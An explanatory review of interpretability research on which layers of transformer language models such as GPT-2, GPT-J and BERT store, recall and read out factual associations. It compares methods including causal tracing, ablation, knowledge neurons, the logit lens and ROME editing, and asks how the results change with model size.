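# Does the layer at which a fact is stored change with the size of a language model?

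## What does it mean to say that a fact is stored at a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar steps called layers. Such a model can complete many factual sentences correctly using only its weights, the numbers set in training, so the weights must contain the facts in some form. Studies of the smallest versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of models, have linked facts to the late layers. Studies of larger models have found them at other depths or spread over many layers, and one proposed explanation is that much of a deep stack is redundant. Whether these results conflict depends on how each study defines the location of a fact.

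### One prompt through a transformer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The model should continue it with "Seattle". A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). For simplicity, we count each word as one token, so the prompt has six. The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream.

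Every layer adds to that stream twice. Its attention sublayer moves information between positions, and only forwards: the vector at "Needle" can take in material from "The" and "Space" but nothing from "downtown". Its MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer, and below simply the MLP layer) processes each position separately. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, with the count of layers starting at 0. Then

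$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\left(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}\right)$$

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{out}^{(l)}\, f\left(W_{in}^{(l)}\, \gamma\left(x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)}\right)\right)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the attention output, $m$ the MLP output, $\gamma$ a normalisation that rescales the vector, and $f$ a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. (Some models, such as the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, run the two sublayers in parallel, so the MLP receives $x_i^{(l)}$ without the attention output.) After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position, "downtown", into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, assigned the right token an average probability of 27.0 percent on 1,000 factual prompts that it completes correctly.

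Since every step is an addition, the final vector in a model of $L$ layers is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A fact therefore need not be stored at a single layer. One layer could add the whole signal for "Seattle", or twelve layers could each add a twelfth of it, and the sum could be the same.

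Because of the forward-only rule, the vector at "Needle" cannot depend on the later words "is in downtown". The model would therefore retrieve the same information about the Space Needle at that position if the prompt continued with words about the tower's height instead.

### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

Most work on fact location concentrates on the MLP layers, largely because of a reading that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed. Leaving out bias terms and normalisation, they write the MLP as

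$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, whose dot product with the incoming vector is large when the input matches a certain pattern. The paired row $v_i$ of the second matrix is a value, a vector that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the match. In the simplest case, one key would match the stream at "Needle" once that stream represents the Seattle landmark, and its value would raise the eventual score of "Seattle".

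The evidence came from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, not from GPT-2. The team sampled ten keys per layer, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Surface patterns dominated layers 0 to 8; for example, one key in layer 0 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns of topic or meaning were more common from layer 9 up, such as a key in layer 15 that responded to passages about television series.

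Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a prediction over the vocabulary and checked it against the word that followed the key's top fragment. Agreement was close to zero up to layer 9 and then rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance. The conversion uses the matrix that the model applies after its last layer, so it can only detect values already in the output's format. They suggest that the lower layers may work in a different vector space, so the result doesn't establish that the upper layers hold the facts.

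The same experiments are evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in a single key-value pair. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 pairs, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. Meng and colleagues therefore treat the whole pattern of activation inside the MLP layer as the key, and the whole second matrix as a map from these patterns to values.

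The account has held up as a description of newer designs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates it with the bias terms included. Many recent models, among them the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, use a gated MLP, which Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, write as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\left((Ax) \odot \sigma(Gx)\right)$$

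where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each stored vector (a column of $B$) now has two keys, one in $A$ and one in $G$, and the product of the two matches sets how much of it the layer adds.

### The four sizes of GPT-2

GPT-2 is useful for studying scale because OpenAI released it in four sizes. The parameter counts, layer counts and widths below come from *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025). Width is the length of the residual stream vector. The last column follows from *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), which gives the inner dimension of a GPT-2 MLP layer as four times the width.

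| Model | Parameters | Layers | Number of last layer | Width | Key-value pairs per MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 | 11 | 768 | 3,072 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 23 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 35 | 1,280 | 5,120 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 48 | 47 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

(Older papers often give 117 and 345 million for the two smallest models. OpenAI later corrected those counts. The figure for XL also appears as 1.5 billion.)

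GPT-2 XL has four times as many layers as GPT-2 Small and about twice the width, giving it roughly 307,000 key-value pairs in total, compared with 37,000. If facts turn up at different layers in the two models, the table alone can't show whether depth, width or total capacity is responsible. In other families, depth and width don't always grow together. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) lists the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3 with 36 layers each and widths of 2,560 and 4,096. A larger model can also have fewer layers. GPT-J has nearly four times the parameters of GPT-2 XL but only 28 layers.

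### Storage, recall and readout

"The layer of a fact" can mean the layer whose weights hold the fact (storage), the layer where the model brings it into the residual stream (recall), or the layer where the model turns it into the output token (readout). Recall and readout happen at particular tokens, but storage has no position in the prompt because a layer applies the same weights at every position.

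Garcia and colleagues offer an exact definition of storage for a single MLP. Let $k_i$ be the input vector for subject $i$, $v_{f(i)}$ the vector of its right answer, and $v_j$ the vector of any other answer. The MLP $g$ stores the set of facts if, for every subject and every wrong answer,

$$\langle g(k_i), v_{f(i)} \rangle > \langle g(k_i), v_j \rangle$$

The margin is the difference between the two sides. When the team placed such an MLP behind a trained attention sublayer, the combination gave wrong answers while the margin was positive but small, because attention passes the MLP a slightly noisy version of $k_i$. An MLP can therefore store a fact that the surrounding model fails to recall.

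When a model has learned its facts from ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which weights store them, so researchers have to infer it. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest set of weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts (that a café is a kind of restaurant, say) while leaving other abilities intact. They found such sets in all four GPT-2 sizes, averaging about 1.4 percent of the weights searched. This is good evidence that a fact can depend on few weights, but it reveals little about depth, because they searched only the upper half of the layers. The sets may also include weights that serve the readout rather than storage, since removing those would suppress a fact too.

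Recall and readout are easier to observe. Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject's vectors, then restored selected internal states to see which brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 prompts, restoring the whole residual stream at one layer helped most at layer 15, at the last subject token ("Needle" in the example). Restoring MLP outputs helped most at the same token, in a run of ten layers centred on layer 17. Restoring attention outputs helped most around layer 32, at the last token of the prompt. They interpret this as MLP layers retrieving the fact at the subject and attention later carrying it to the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

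Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found a similar division with a different method, again in GPT-2 XL and also in GPT-J. They translated the stream at the last subject token into vocabulary entries. For "Iron Man", after forty of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the top entries included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". These were all associated with the subject, but no single answer stood out, as one would expect at a position that has no access to the question. Cancelling the outputs of early MLP layers cut the share of related words by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent. The specific answer emerged later, mostly through attention in the upper layers, whose output ranked the model's eventual answer first for 68.2 percent of the queries.

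The two studies emphasize different layers in recall, early MLP layers in the first and middle ones in the second, although both examined the same model with prompts from the same dataset. The first measured how rich the subject's vector is in related words, while the second measured how far restoring a state recovers one particular answer. The 2023 study also suggests that MLP layers are not the only place where facts are stored. In 30.2 percent of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer) had the link from subject to answer in its own weights.

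The separation is cleanest for facts that researchers insert themselves, because they know which weights they changed. Meng and colleagues made GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris by altering one matrix in MLP layer 18, well below the attention peak near layer 32. When they instead fine-tuned a single MLP layer on each new fact, layer 1 gave the best results. They report on the project's web page that changing the attention weights at the late attention peak taught the model the new sentence but did not generalize to paraphrases. Such a change seems to alter the model's output for one wording without changing the underlying association.

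### Three meanings of "stable across scale"

Suppose a measurement places a fact at layer 9 of a 12-layer model. The claim that this location is stable across model sizes can then imply three different predictions for a 48-layer model.

If the layer number stays the same, the fact is at layer 9 in both models, which is late in the small model and early in the large one.

The relative depth of a layer is its number, counting from 0, divided by the number of the last layer, so the first layer has a relative depth of 0 and the last has a relative depth of 1. If a fact is stored at the same relative depth in a larger model, its layer number is higher. For example, layer 9 of a 12-layer model has a relative depth of 9/11, or 0.82. In a 48-layer model, the layer at that relative depth is 0.82 × 47, or about layer 38, while layer 9 has a relative depth of only 0.19.

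If the degree of concentration stays the same across model sizes, the measured effect should spread equally widely in the small and large models, but it could be at any depth. For example, if layer 9 accounts for 40 percent of the effect in the small model (an invented figure), then one layer of the large model should also account for 40 percent. A more lenient version of the prediction adjusts for the number of layers. One layer of 12 is the same fraction of a model as four layers of 48, so four neighbouring layers of the large model should together account for 40 percent.

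These can change independently of one another. A fact could keep the same relative depth but spread from one layer to twenty, and "layer 38" would then be only the middle of a broad range. A comparison between models also has to use the same measured quantity in each. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP peak is at layer 17 (relative depth 0.36) and the attention peak is at layer 32 (0.68). Comparing recall, measured at the MLPs, in one model with readout, measured at attention, in another would therefore show a large shift even if both peaks had the same relative depths in the two models.

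Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs in runs of ten layers because restoring one layer at a time had almost no effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information accumulates across layers. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well. Discussions of redundancy tend to confuse such possibilities, so they need separate names. A layer is dispensable if removing it does little harm to performance on a stated test. A fact is duplicated if several layers hold it and any one of them is enough to produce it. A fact is divided if several layers each contribute a part and the model needs their sum. Removing one layer may have little visible effect on either a duplicated or a finely divided fact, so telling them apart requires intervening on several layers, separately and together.

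## How is a fact's layer measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Researchers infer which layer stores a fact mainly with five methods: causal tracing, ablation, gradient attribution, the logit lens and editing. Editing changes the weights, but the other four read or alter the vectors that the weights produce while the model processes a prompt, so they give only indirect evidence of where a fact is stored.

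### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt. For the earlier prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", the right answer $o$ is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every internal vector. The answer has probability $P[o]$.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's embeddings (the vectors for "The Space Needle" before layer 0). Meng and colleagues use normally distributed noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. The probability falls to $P_*[o]$.
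3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one vector, at position $i$ and layer $l$, with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual, and the answer has probability $P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,x_i^{(l)}}[o]$.

The total effect measures the damage from the noise, and the indirect effect measures how much of it one restored vector repairs:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

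$$\mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,x_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.30 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run (these numbers are invented). The total effect is 0.25. If restoring the stream at "Needle" on entry to layer 15 raises the probability to 0.17, the indirect effect is 0.12, or 48 percent of the total. Restoring the same position at layer 40 might raise it only to 0.06, because most of the attention that carries information from "Needle" to "downtown" happens in earlier layers. Restoring the final vector at "downtown" always returns the probability to 0.30, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone.

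In GPT-2 XL, the average total effect over 1,000 prompts was 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the best single vector, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. That vector contains everything the layers below had added, so the peak doesn't mean that layer 15 supplied the fact. Restoring MLP outputs over ten consecutive layers recovered at most 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token.

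Meng and colleagues also restored the stream while freezing that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoration then lost its effect at the lowest layers but kept most of it at higher layers. Apparently, a clean early vector helps only because later MLP layers process it, and that processing is complete by the higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such change. These results are better evidence for the role of the middle MLP layers than the peak itself is.

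Causal tracing detects recall at the subject token. At the last token, it detects readout and the transfer of information that precedes it. It doesn't detect storage directly, because an MLP layer with a large effect may be transforming something that another component retrieved.

### The window and the noise

The value that Meng and colleagues plot for MLP outputs at layer $l$ comes from restoring layers $l-4$ to $l+5$, with the run cut short at either end of the model. Ten layers are a very different share of the depth in different models:

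| Model | Layers | Ten layers as a share of depth | Layers at which the full window fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 83% | 3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 42% | 15 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 36% | 19 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 28% | 27 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21% | 39 |

If MLP layer 5 of GPT-2 Small supplied a fact by itself, every window centred on layers 0 to 9 would include that layer, so the plot would show a plateau across ten of the model's twelve layers. If MLP layer 22 of GPT-2 XL supplied a fact by itself, the plateau would run from layer 17 to layer 26, a relative depth of 0.36 to 0.55. The first fact would look spread over nearly the whole model and the second fairly local, although each depends on a single layer. A fixed window can therefore make facts seem more concentrated in deeper models when nothing about them has changed.

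The shortened windows at the ends cause a second distortion. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J with windows of one, three, five and ten layers. Wider windows produced larger effects and also changed the layer at which individual facts peaked. With ten-layer windows, many facts peaked at layer 4 or 23, but these clusters shifted towards layers 0 and 27 when the windows were narrower. This is mostly because a ten-layer window centred on layer 0 restores only about five layers, while one centred on layer 4 restores all ten, which gives layer 4 an advantage over the layers below it. Those four lower layers are a seventh of GPT-J but would be a third of GPT-2 Small, where the full window would fit only at layers 4, 5 and 6, which biases any peak towards the middle.

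One could scale the window with depth, using two layers in GPT-2 Small and eight in GPT-2 XL, but restoring two layers may be too little to produce a visible effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also compared the effect of patching a window with the summed effects of patching single layers, and found more pronounced peaks with windows. Some of a window's effect therefore comes from its layers acting together and can't be divided among them. The safest way to compare model sizes is probably to report results for several window widths and see which conclusions hold for all of them.

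The kind of corruption also matters. In 145 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one (the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example) instead of adding noise. With five-layer windows, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing the subject gave a barely noticeable one. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

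Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend replacement. They don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. Part of the gap may instead arise because the original and replacement subjects are similar. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous monuments in European capitals, so replacing one with the other leaves much of the subject's information in place, and restoration has less to repair.

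Meng and colleagues reported that their results were robust to different noise settings, but this covers only one way of corrupting the subject. The strength of the noise also needs adjusting from model to model, because embeddings differ in magnitude and weak noise does too little damage to repair. Comparing two sizes of model therefore requires adjusting at least two settings, the window and the noise.

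### Ablation and knowledge neurons

Ablation removes a component from the clean run to test whether the model needs it, whereas restoration tests whether the component is enough to bring an answer back. For example, Hase and colleagues set the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at the subject tokens and measured what share of the answer's probability was lost.

If several layers each hold a copy of a fact, restoring any one of them should recover most of the answer, but ablating one should have almost no effect. If the fact is instead split into small parts across many layers, both effects should be small. Restoring single MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL has a negligible effect, which is evidence against duplication there. This evidence isn't decisive, because the corrupted outputs of the other layers may drown out a correct one.

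Ablation detects anything the model needs, which can be storage, recall, readout or general processing unrelated to the fact. Zhang and Nanda note that MLP layer 0 has a large influence on GPT-2's output whatever the task, so a study that looked only for the layer whose ablation does the most damage could place every fact there. Comparing the damage with that on unrelated prompts helps to identify general processing. Ablating one token position at a time helps to separate recall from readout, because damage at the subject token suggests recall and damage at the last token suggests readout.

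Gradient attribution works at a finer grain. Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a fact depends on a handful of "knowledge neurons". A neuron in this sense is one key-value pair in an MLP layer, and its activation $w$ is the strength with which the key matches. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, write the score of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ as

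$$\alpha_i^{(l)} = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma\, \bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\gamma$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P(w)$ the probability of the right answer when the activation is $w$. In words, one raises the activation gradually from zero to its actual value and adds up the resulting changes in probability. When only one neuron varies, as in this formula, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is exactly the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero. If the answer has a probability of 0.30 with the neuron and 0.26 without it (again invented), the score is 0.04. The score is therefore an ablation of a single neuron, and it will also miss duplicated facts.

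Niu and colleagues select the neurons for a fact by keeping those that reach 20 percent of the highest score on at least 70 percent of the prompts. They then adjust the 70 percent threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons remain. The small number of neurons per fact is partly a result of this procedure, so it isn't independent evidence that facts are stored in few neurons.

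Attribution doesn't distinguish neurons that store a fact from neurons that help turn it into a word (readout), since both can raise the probability of an answer such as "Seattle". Knowledge neurons typically lie in the topmost layers, where readout takes place, so it is hard to rule out that they contribute to readout instead of storing the fact.

Meng and colleagues also compared integrated gradients, the family of methods this score belongs to, with causal tracing on the same prompts. Unlike the causal tracing results, the gradient maps were scattered and didn't show the last subject token or the middle MLP layers as important. The researchers concluded that causal tracing is more informative and that gradients respond mostly to local features. But they inspected a few maps by eye, with no independent knowledge of where the facts were stored. They also mapped whole vectors rather than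 scoring neurons, so they didn't test Dai's method directly. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of method alone could explain why a gradient study of one model and a tracing study of another report different layers.

### The logit lens

The logit lens reads intermediate vectors as if they were final ones. It takes the stream at some layer, applies the model's last normalisation $\gamma_f$ and its output matrix $W_U$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

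$$p_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \gamma_f\left(x_i^{(l)}\right)\right)$$

At "downtown", the word "Seattle" might rank 9,000th at layer 10, 40th at layer 25 and first from layer 35 on (invented figures). The layer at which it reaches first place measures readout. The lens can reveal recall if it is applied at "Needle" instead. Geva, Bastings and colleagues used it this way to find "Marvel" and "Stark" in the vector for "Iron Man". The lens doesn't detect storage in either case, and because it changes nothing in the model, it can't establish that later layers use the information it reveals.

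The lens detects only what is already in the output's format, as does the test that Geva, Schuster and colleagues applied to value vectors. An answer can be present at layer 12, but the lens may not detect it until layer 30. If deeper models keep their vectors in a different format for longer, the lens would show facts appearing later in those models even if storage and recall hadn't moved.

### Editing

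Editing looks like the natural test of storage. Meng and colleagues moved the Space Needle to Paris with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP layer. It takes as the key $k_*$ the activation pattern inside the layer at "Needle", averaged over 50 random contexts. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

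$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur and limits how much the edit disturbs other facts. Multiplying out gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the chosen layer now returns the new value for this key. A successful edit shows that the layer can hold such a fact, but it doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

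It is also easy to succeed on the edited sentence. On a set of question-answering prompts, ROME succeeded for 99.8 percent of the edits to GPT-2 XL, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded for 99.6 percent.

Hase and colleagues asked whether causal tracing predicts where edits work. Their 652 facts were ones that GPT-J completes correctly, from the same dataset that Meng and colleagues had used. They traced each fact with five-layer windows and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They measured success by the rewrite score, the gain in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

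$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{after}} - p_{\mathrm{before}}}{1 - p_{\mathrm{before}}}$$

The rewrite score did not rise with the tracing effect at the edited layer, although it should if facts are easiest to change where tracing places them. At layer 5, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so they call this layer 6.) In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

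The first of these percentages probably reflects little more than the difference between the last layer and the others. ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was hardly any variation left for tracing to explain. But the negative result doesn't depend on this ceiling, because it also holds for how well an edit carried over to paraphrases, which varied much more within layers. The choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of the variance in that measure, and adding tracing raised the figure to just 30.3 percent.

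Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to causal tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance in rewrite scores. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Locating facts by zero ablation instead of tracing didn't predict edit success either.

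They suggest that editing shows where a fact can be overridden, not where the model stores it. Information accumulates over many layers, and one edited layer can apparently add a signal strong enough to outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They leave this as a hypothesis and note one difficulty with it. Arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so one would expect it to matter where information enters the residual stream.

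Under this reply, causal tracing isn't refuted, because tracing and editing may measure different things. But successful edits then can't confirm a tracing result either, although Meng and colleagues offered ROME partly for that purpose. Wang and Veitch (2025) make the point more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location, and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model to behave in the desired way.

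### Which layer to edit in a new model

These results suggest skipping the trace when editing a model that nobody has studied. Even in the task where tracing was most predictive, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always pick an early-to-middle MLP layer. A more reliable approach is to try the intended editing method at a range of layers on a sample of facts, and to test each edited model on paraphrases and unrelated facts as well as the edited sentence.

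The best layer to edit depends on the criterion. In GPT-J, edits at later layers did less damage to the subject's other properties, but most other scores were better at earlier layers. The best layer also depends on the editing method. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single MLP layer, layer 1 worked best in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. When they limited how far each weight could move, they chose layer 0 in both models.

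The best edit layer for the unrestricted version moved from a relative depth of 0.02 in one model to 0.78 in the other, while the best edit layer for the restricted version stayed where it was. Treating the best edit layer as the location of facts would therefore give contradictory answers about whether the facts had moved.

### Does the result belong to the fact?

If a layer or a neuron holds a fact, the measurement should find it however one phrases the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked this for knowledge neurons. They located the neurons for several wordings of each fact and computed the share that recurred:

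$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. With a static threshold, 42 percent of facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods in GPT-2, 55 percent in LLaMA2-7b and 77 percent in LLaMA3-8b. This steady increase with newer and larger models depends on the threshold. With one fitted to the distribution of scores, the figures were 53, 70 and 70 percent. Even consistent facts had average scores of only 0.14 to 0.30, so most of their neurons appeared for only one wording.

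Erasing the neurons supports the same reading. When Chen and colleagues set the weights of the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact to zero, the effect hardly carried over to other wordings (a score of 0.04 out of 1 in LLaMA3-8b, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts). Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score to 0.40, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons belong to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects among them.

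Neurons can change while the layer stays the same, so this doesn't settle the question of depth. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, come closer to it. They took 1,000 facts in five wordings each and compared the results of three localisation methods in GPT-J, among them knowledge neurons and causal tracing. The highest average overlap between wordings for any method was 37.3 percent. (The paper credits this figure to causal tracing in its introduction and to knowledge neurons in its results, where causal tracing has 32.7 percent.)

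The causal tracing test compared the top three layers for each wording. An overlap of about a third means that two wordings typically shared one of their three layers. The overlap expected by chance is about 11 percent, so the method does find some stability, but not much. The test is also rather strict about depth, because it counts a move from layer 5 to layer 6 as a complete miss.

Huang and colleagues then compared the located neurons with an equal number of random ones. Doubling the activations raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1 percent of cases for located neurons and 72.3 percent for random ones. Setting the activations to zero lowered that probability in 72.4 percent of cases for located neurons and 82.6 percent for random ones, the opposite of what one would expect. They also edited GPT-J at different layers and found that other layers worked about as well as ROME's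 default. From these results they infer that individual facts cannot be localised, though groups of neurons for broader abilities such as arithmetic can.

These results seem too weak to show that facts have no stable location. The failure of three methods to find one doesn't prove that none exists, and the comparison with random neurons counts only whether the probability rose or fell, not by how much. But the results are good evidence against trusting the layer that one of these methods reports for one fact in one wording. Averages over many facts and wordings are safer, and comparisons between models need such averages.

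Niu and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the same procedure also finds neurons for grammar. In BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, they searched for neurons that link "this" and "that" to singular nouns and "these" and "those" to plural ones. The same neuron in layer 9 appeared for every pair with a plural determiner, and the same neuron in layer 10 appeared for most pairs with a singular one. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. By their measures, grammar was as localised as facts were, and in the same top layers.

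Suppressing the grammar neurons had a real but small effect, reversing at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices. In earlier tests that Niu and colleagues cite, editing knowledge neurons changed the model's answer in between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of cases. ROME changed answers far more reliably, but its edits were narrow. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is" with a statement that Ottawa was the capital. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of token use rather than knowledge. The results could also mean that the model stores a fact separately for each direction in which a sentence can express it.

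Whichever description is right, the overlap with grammar makes the late position of these neurons weaker evidence that facts are stored in late layers. Choosing between "this" and "these" requires no fact about the world, yet the neurons that influence the choice lie at the same depth as those for capitals and birthplaces. If the method mostly detects the step at which the model selects its next word, the neurons it finds would be concentrated in the last few layers.

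## Where do the smallest GPT-2 models hold facts?

GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so its late MLP layers are roughly layers 8 to 11. Little direct evidence shows that it stores facts there. The best-known evidence comes from BERT, and most measurements on GPT-2 Small concern readout rather than storage. No published study seems to have removed or restored each MLP layer of the 12-layer model over a large set of factual prompts, although that experiment would address the question most directly.

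### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT-base, which matches GPT-2 Small in depth, width and MLP size. They took 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "capital of", with about nine wordings per relation, and scored the neurons by gradient attribution. They identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the topmost layers. They found two neurons for the capital of Ireland, in the layers they label 9 and 10, and four for Kuwait's continent, in layers 6, 9 and 10.

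Setting these neurons to zero cut the right answer's probability by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The neurons that affected the answers were also fairly specific, since two facts from different relations shared only 0.09 of them on average.

But BERT, unlike GPT-2, fills in masked words, and each position can take in information from every other, including later words. The vector at "Ireland" can therefore depend on a question that follows it, so BERT doesn't have to retrieve general information at the subject first and select the answer later.

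Dai and colleagues also scored neurons only at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer. If an MLP layer retrieved "Dublin" at the position of "Ireland", their layer distribution would not include that retrieval. Their result is good evidence that neurons in late layers influence the answer at the masked position, but it doesn't show where the information came from.

Two comparisons suggest that the late location doesn't carry over to models that predict the next token. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports knowledge neurons mainly in the final layers of a multilingual BERT, but in early, middle and final layers of a multilingual GPT. *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compares edits at different depths. In BERT-like models, edits to the last layers scored 78.7 percent and edits to the middle layers 77.9, which is hardly a difference.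 In BLOOM, a next-token model, the middle layers were clearly better, at 70.0 percent compared with 59.2 for the last layers. (Edit success is weak evidence of storage, as Hase and colleagues showed.)

### The late layers of GPT-2

Niu and colleagues applied the neuron search to GPT-2 as well as BERT, and their layer and neuron numbers fit the 12-layer GPT-2 model. The neurons they list by layer are for grammar rather than facts, but they show that the method does not always find neurons in the top layers of GPT-2. For verbs that agree with a singular subject, all five neurons were in layers 10 and 11, the top two. For singular nouns that agree with "this" or "that", 11 of the 14 neurons were in layer 0.

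Some evidence from GPT-2 supports the view that facts are stored in late layers. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) ranks attention and MLP layers by how much they contribute to the final prediction, and interprets both kinds as storing knowledge. In both a GPT-2 model and Llama, the ten highest-ranked layers are all deep. Like the gradient scores, however, this ranking can't distinguish layers that store a fact from layers that read it out.

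*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint, has the clearest figures for readout in GPT-2 Small. Balogh applied the logit lens to 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. He also used a tuned lens, which can detect predictions that aren't yet in the output's format because it has a trained translation for each layer. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which each lens ranked the correct next token first.

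| After layer | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
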